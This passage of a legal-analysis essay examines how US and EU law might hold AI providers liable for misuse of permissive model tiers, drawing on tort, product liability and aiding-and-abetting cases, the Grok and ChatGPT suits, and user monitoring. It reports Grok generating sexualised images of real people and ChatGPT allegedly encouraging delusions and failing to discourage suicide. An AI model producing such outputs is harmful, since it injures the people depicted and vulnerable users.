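Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused harm by breaching it. American courts seldom require one person to control what another does. One exception is negligent entrustment. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, applies it to suppliers who know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use what they supply dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend.

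A user's choice of the permissive tier is much weaker evidence of likely harm than a buyer's drunkenness. In the worked example, only 3% of the permissive tier's users are misusers, so the provider can't say that any given user is likely to do harm. New York's highest court rejected a similar claim in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), where victims of shootings argued that gun makers should have been more careful about which dealers they supplied. The court held that foreseeable harm doesn't by itself create a duty, and that negligent entrustment requires knowledge about the person who receives the gun.

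A detector can give a provider that knowledge. In the open menu's permissive tier, a flagged account has a 73% chance of belonging to a misuser, so a provider that ignores the flag arguably has "reason to know". But a court might refuse to extend the rule to online services, because the rule developed around physical things such as cars and guns.

If the provider does owe a duty, sorting affects how much care it must take. Judge Learned Hand's formula, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), treats a company as careless if it omits a precaution when

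B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. In the earlier monitoring example, a review cost $20, while P × L for a random account was about $30 in the permissive tier and 41 cents in the strict one. A provider that reviewed no random accounts could therefore be negligent in the permissive tier but not in the strict tier.

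A provider would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen misuse of its permissive tier, since the tier exists to answer requests that the strict tier refuses. The Pennsylvania Attorney General made this argument about Grok, calling users' behaviour "all too predictable". The user's crime doesn't necessarily excuse the provider if that crime is the danger the provider should have guarded against. A more common obstacle is that courts rarely award negligence damages to a stranger who has lost only money. A patient injured when ransomware shuts down a hospital therefore has a better claim than someone who pays a fake invoice.

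### The strict tier as a safer design

Product liability law focuses on the product, whoever used it. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". States differ in how closely they follow this test. In California, once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

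The provider's strict tier is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, because the provider already built it and sells it. Sometimes both tiers use the same underlying model, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. But the victim must also show that the permissive tier wasn't reasonably safe without the strict tier's restrictions, and a court would consider how much those restrictions hinder honest users. In the worked example, the strict tier refuses 20% of requests from people with dual-use work, so a security tester would find it a poor substitute for the permissive tier.

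A victim could make a stronger case by proposing a design that kept most of the tier's value. For Grok, that might be a photo editor that refused to undress people. For a security model, it might be a gate, which in the worked example keeps out most misusers but also some honest users. The provider could reply that a gate is a decision about whom to serve and not part of the product's design.

Courts have already considered whether a manufacturer is liable for making a safety feature optional. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus company had declined an optional alarm that sounds when a bus reverses, and a reversing bus injured one of the company's drivers. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for leaving the choice to the buyer. The ruling required that the buyer knew the product and the option well, that the bus was reasonably safe without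 the alarm in some normal uses, and that the buyer was in a position to weigh the risks.

A hospital's security team would meet the conditions of the *Scarangella* defence. A fraudster also knows what the permissive tier leaves out, but can't be trusted to weigh the risk to his victims. The defence therefore suits a gated tier better than an open one, because the provider of a gated tier has checked who is choosing it.

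A strict tier can also be easier to use as evidence than a later repair. X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, after the first wave of complaints. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, victims can't use such later measures to prove that the earlier design was defective, although they may use them to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies it. The rule doesn't exclude evidence of a strict tier that was already on sale when the harm occurred.

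The law is unsettled on whether an AI model counts as a product. DLA Piper (2024) describes social media litigation in which a court let some design claims proceed and partly rejected the companies' argument that their platforms weren't products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A court could treat a complaint that a model should have refused a request as either kind of claim.

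In the social media case, the court also dismissed some claims against the companies under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. An AI provider has a weaker argument for this protection because its own model writes the answer, though the user supplies the request. Courts have not yet settled whether the protection covers AI providers.

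### Helping a user commit a crime

A provider may also be liable for aiding its users' wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has interpreted this liability narrowly in three recent cases. In the first, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul argued that Facebook, Twitter and Google had knowingly let the terrorist group ISIS use their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding requires a company to take part in the wrongdoing consciously and culpably, in a way that helps it succeed, and these companies had treated ISIS much like any other user.

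The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion in the second case, in which Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers. The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. It still rejected the suit, because knowing that criminal misuse will happen "in some fraction of cases" doesn't make an ordinary merchant liable for it.

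The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider whose subscribers shared music illegally. The Court overturned the verdict against Cox, which had originally included $1 billion in damages. It held that a service is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended that use. A copyright owner can show intent by proving either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use.

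The table compares these cases with two older ones that the Court discussed.

| Case | What the company supplied | Its connection with the wrongdoing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Sales* (1943) | Morphine by post | Sold one doctor 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month, with discounts for his largest orders, despite official warnings | Convicted |
| *Grokster* (2005) | File-sharing software | Promoted it as a tool for infringing copyright | A jury could find it liable |
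| *Taamneh* (2023) | Social media | Knew that ISIS used its platform | Not liable |
| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Guns, through distributors | Knew that some dealers supplied traffickers | Not liable |
| *Cox* (2026) | Internet access | Received 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years | Not liable |

A provider that offers everyone a permissive tier on the same terms, knowing that 3% of the tier's users misuse it, looks most like the gun manufacturers. It would also pass the tailoring test in *Cox*, since the other 97% are innocent. An app that only undressed people in photos might fail that test.

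Calling a service "uncensored" probably doesn't change this on its own, because the word also attracts novelists and people tired of false refusals. Mexico made a comparable argument about guns with Spanish-language names, which it said drug cartels coveted. The Court answered that they might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. An advertisement that promised help with phishing or with undressing a colleague would be much closer to *Grokster*.

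Advertisements aimed at people whom another AI company has refused are harder to judge. In *Grokster*, the software companies advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter what people shared, and earned more as use grew. But people leave strict AI models for many legitimate reasons, so advertising to them is weaker evidence that a provider wants to help criminals.

Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the reasoning, described a customer much like a misuser who switches to a permissive model. He tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, the new provider could sell him the connection without any liability. She would have asked whether the provider knew enough about a specific wrongdoer for a court to infer that it meant to help.

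These cases don't settle the law for AI. *Taamneh* concerned an antiterrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* concerned a law that protects the gun industry, and *Cox* concerned copyright law. State courts can develop their own rules for ordinary harms, and Mentzer (2025) observes that older decisions on aiding and abetting "have rarely been lucid". An AI provider also knows more than Cox did, since Cox could trace piracy to a household's connection but not to the person responsible. The AI provider can see the account and the request, and its model produces the text or image that does the harm. A court could reasonably treat producing that output as the provider's own act instead of a failure to stop someone else's.

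### The suits over Grok and ChatGPT

The suits over Grok focus on the company's own conduct. On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The company responds that bad actors misused Grok, that it promptly tightened its protections, and that it reports offenders to the police and acts against their accounts.

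A state that challenges a company's own design and marketing may avoid much of the difficulty in *Taamneh*, because it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to help any particular user. If Virginia can prove its account of the marketing, it would also have better evidence than Mexico did that the company sought to profit from the harmful use itself.

The states had warned xAI, which developed Grok, months earlier. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* summarises a letter in which 35 attorneys general accepted that other AI services had similar problems but said that Grok "merits special attention". They also demanded that safeguards do more than put the creation of such images behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*. Restricting access only by payment is therefore unlikely to satisfy them.

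Victims are suing too. A proposed class action filed on 23 January in federal court in California alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused xAI's requests to pause the case or move it to Texas. Liability remains undecided. Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI also trained Grok on the abusive images Grok had generated.

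The state suits against OpenAI concern a mainstream model that allegedly refused too few requests. Eight attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

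In many of these allegations, the user was the one harmed, so they are only partly about misuse. They still matter for a provider that offers both strict and permissive tiers, because they depend on what the company promised. A provider that openly says its permissive tier refuses little is harder to accuse of deceiving customers about safety. However, a victim could use the same statement to argue that the provider knew the tier would attract misuse.

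### The European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the provider was careless.

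A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's introduction says includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. Its examples are a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children. Deliberate fraud is quite different, so a provider could argue that its product need not be safe against criminals. But if the product is defective, a criminal's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the provider's liability.

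Under the directive, a product isn't defective just because a better one is on the market. A European victim therefore can't win just by showing that a strict tier exists, although the strict tier could support other evidence about the safety people are entitled to expect.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial losses and violations of privacy, so someone who sends money to a fraudster would have no claim. A person who becomes clinically depressed after someone uses a model to undress her in a photo might have one. If ransomware shut down a hospital, an injured patient could have a claim, but the hospital couldn't claim compensation for its own lost data.

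The EU's AI Act addresses misuse more directly, but only for the largest risks. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its introduction lists intentional misuse, chemical and biological weapons, and offensive hacking among the risks to consider. A provider with a permissive tier would have to include that tier in its risk assessment. An individual fraud would be far too small to count as a systemic risk, although the Union's recent ban on nudification tools covers one common form of individual abuse.

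The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models and can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't entitle victims to damages, but it could help them indirectly, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm they suffered. It is unclear whether the duties on general-purpose models count as such requirements.

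### Free and open-source models

The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result for free would normally be exempt. The exemption ends if the supplier charges a price or, in most cases, collects users' personal data in return. A company that builds a paid service on the hobbyist's model would be liable for defects in the service, including defects in the free model.

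The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. People who modify a model can also become providers, generally when the modification uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Removing safeguards takes far less, so the makers of uncensored models will almost never reach that threshold.

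American law has no similar exemption. Strict product liability usually applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products, which excludes most hobbyists, but anyone can be sued for negligence. Suing is often impractical, though, because many uncensored models come from people who use pseudonyms and have little money. In both places, the law puts the most pressure on companies that sell access and the least on people who release free models that nobody monitors.

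### Does checking users reduce the risk or add to it?

Verifying and monitoring users helps a provider show that it took care, but it also creates records of what the provider knew. American law once penalized online services for this kind of effort. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a court held that a service that didn't review its users' posts wasn't liable for a defamatory one. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), another court treated a service as a publisher because it moderated its forums. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly to remove this penalty for moderation. If Section 230 doesn't cover what AI models write, AI providers could face a similar problem.

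Under *Cox*, knowing that users infringe copyright creates less legal risk for a provider than it might fear. Cox won even though it ended service for only 32 subscribers over infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying. Knowledge of misuse carries more risk under negligence law. If a provider never reviewed the accounts its detector flagged, a victim's lawyer could obtain the list and ask why the provider kept serving them.

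A provider without a detector would have no such list, but it would have to explain why it offered a permissive tier without a detector. It couldn't defend itself solely by showing that its competitors had none either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most tugboats had none. A provider that doesn't monitor its users is in an even worse position if its competitors do, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

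The provider's safest course is probably to monitor the permissive tier and act on what it finds, even though monitoring gives it knowledge of misuse. Collecting flags and ignoring them is the riskiest course.

Banks have long faced the same dilemma. Since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, American banks have had to collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify this information well enough to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. They must also report suspicious transactions to the government.

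These duties have rarely made banks liable to victims. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a man who had sent money to a fraudster's bank account sued the bank. The appeals court ruled that the bank owed no duty of care to someone who wasn't its customer, and that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law on reporting, gave him no right to sue. Victims can still sue a bank for aiding a fraud, but courts often require proof that it actually knew about the fraud, not just that it missed warning signs.

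AI providers lack some of the legal protection that banks have. Regulations define an adequate identity check for banks, and federal law shields banks from civil claims for reporting a customer. Verification for permissive AI models is mostly voluntary, so a court would have to decide afterwards whether it was adequate. A law modelled on the banking rules could set a standard for identity checks and protect providers that report misuse in good faith. It would do less to establish what users intend, since a bank's identity check confirms who a customer is but not what the money is for.

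### What terms of use can and can't do

Nearly every provider's terms prohibit misuse and make users responsible for what they do. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and the victim of a fraud or a fake image usually hasn't agreed to the terms. One of the four plaintiffs described in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* isn't alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to alter images of her as a child.

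Even victims who use the service may dispute its terms. The other three plaintiffs use X, whose terms require users to sue in northern Texas. The company says each of them clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers reply that the company has produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by KQED, says courts are inconsistent about such updates and that the details of the screen matter a lot. A user who agrees to sue in Texas also keeps the right to sue.

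Terms are more useful against the misuser. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly breaking its terms by using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. xAI wants damages and a court order, but it can't collect damages from a misuser who can't pay, and winning wouldn't cancel any claim a victim has against xAI.

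Terms can also be evidence of what a provider intended. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Cox's contract prohibited infringement, and it counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as signs that the company had discouraged infringement. A prohibition would be weaker evidence if the provider never enforced it or advertised the use it forbade.

Contract terms between businesses can shift the cost more effectively. But even under the promise that OpenAI requires of its biology customers, a victim can still sue OpenAI, which would then have to recover the money from the customer. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive explicitly prevents any contract from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.
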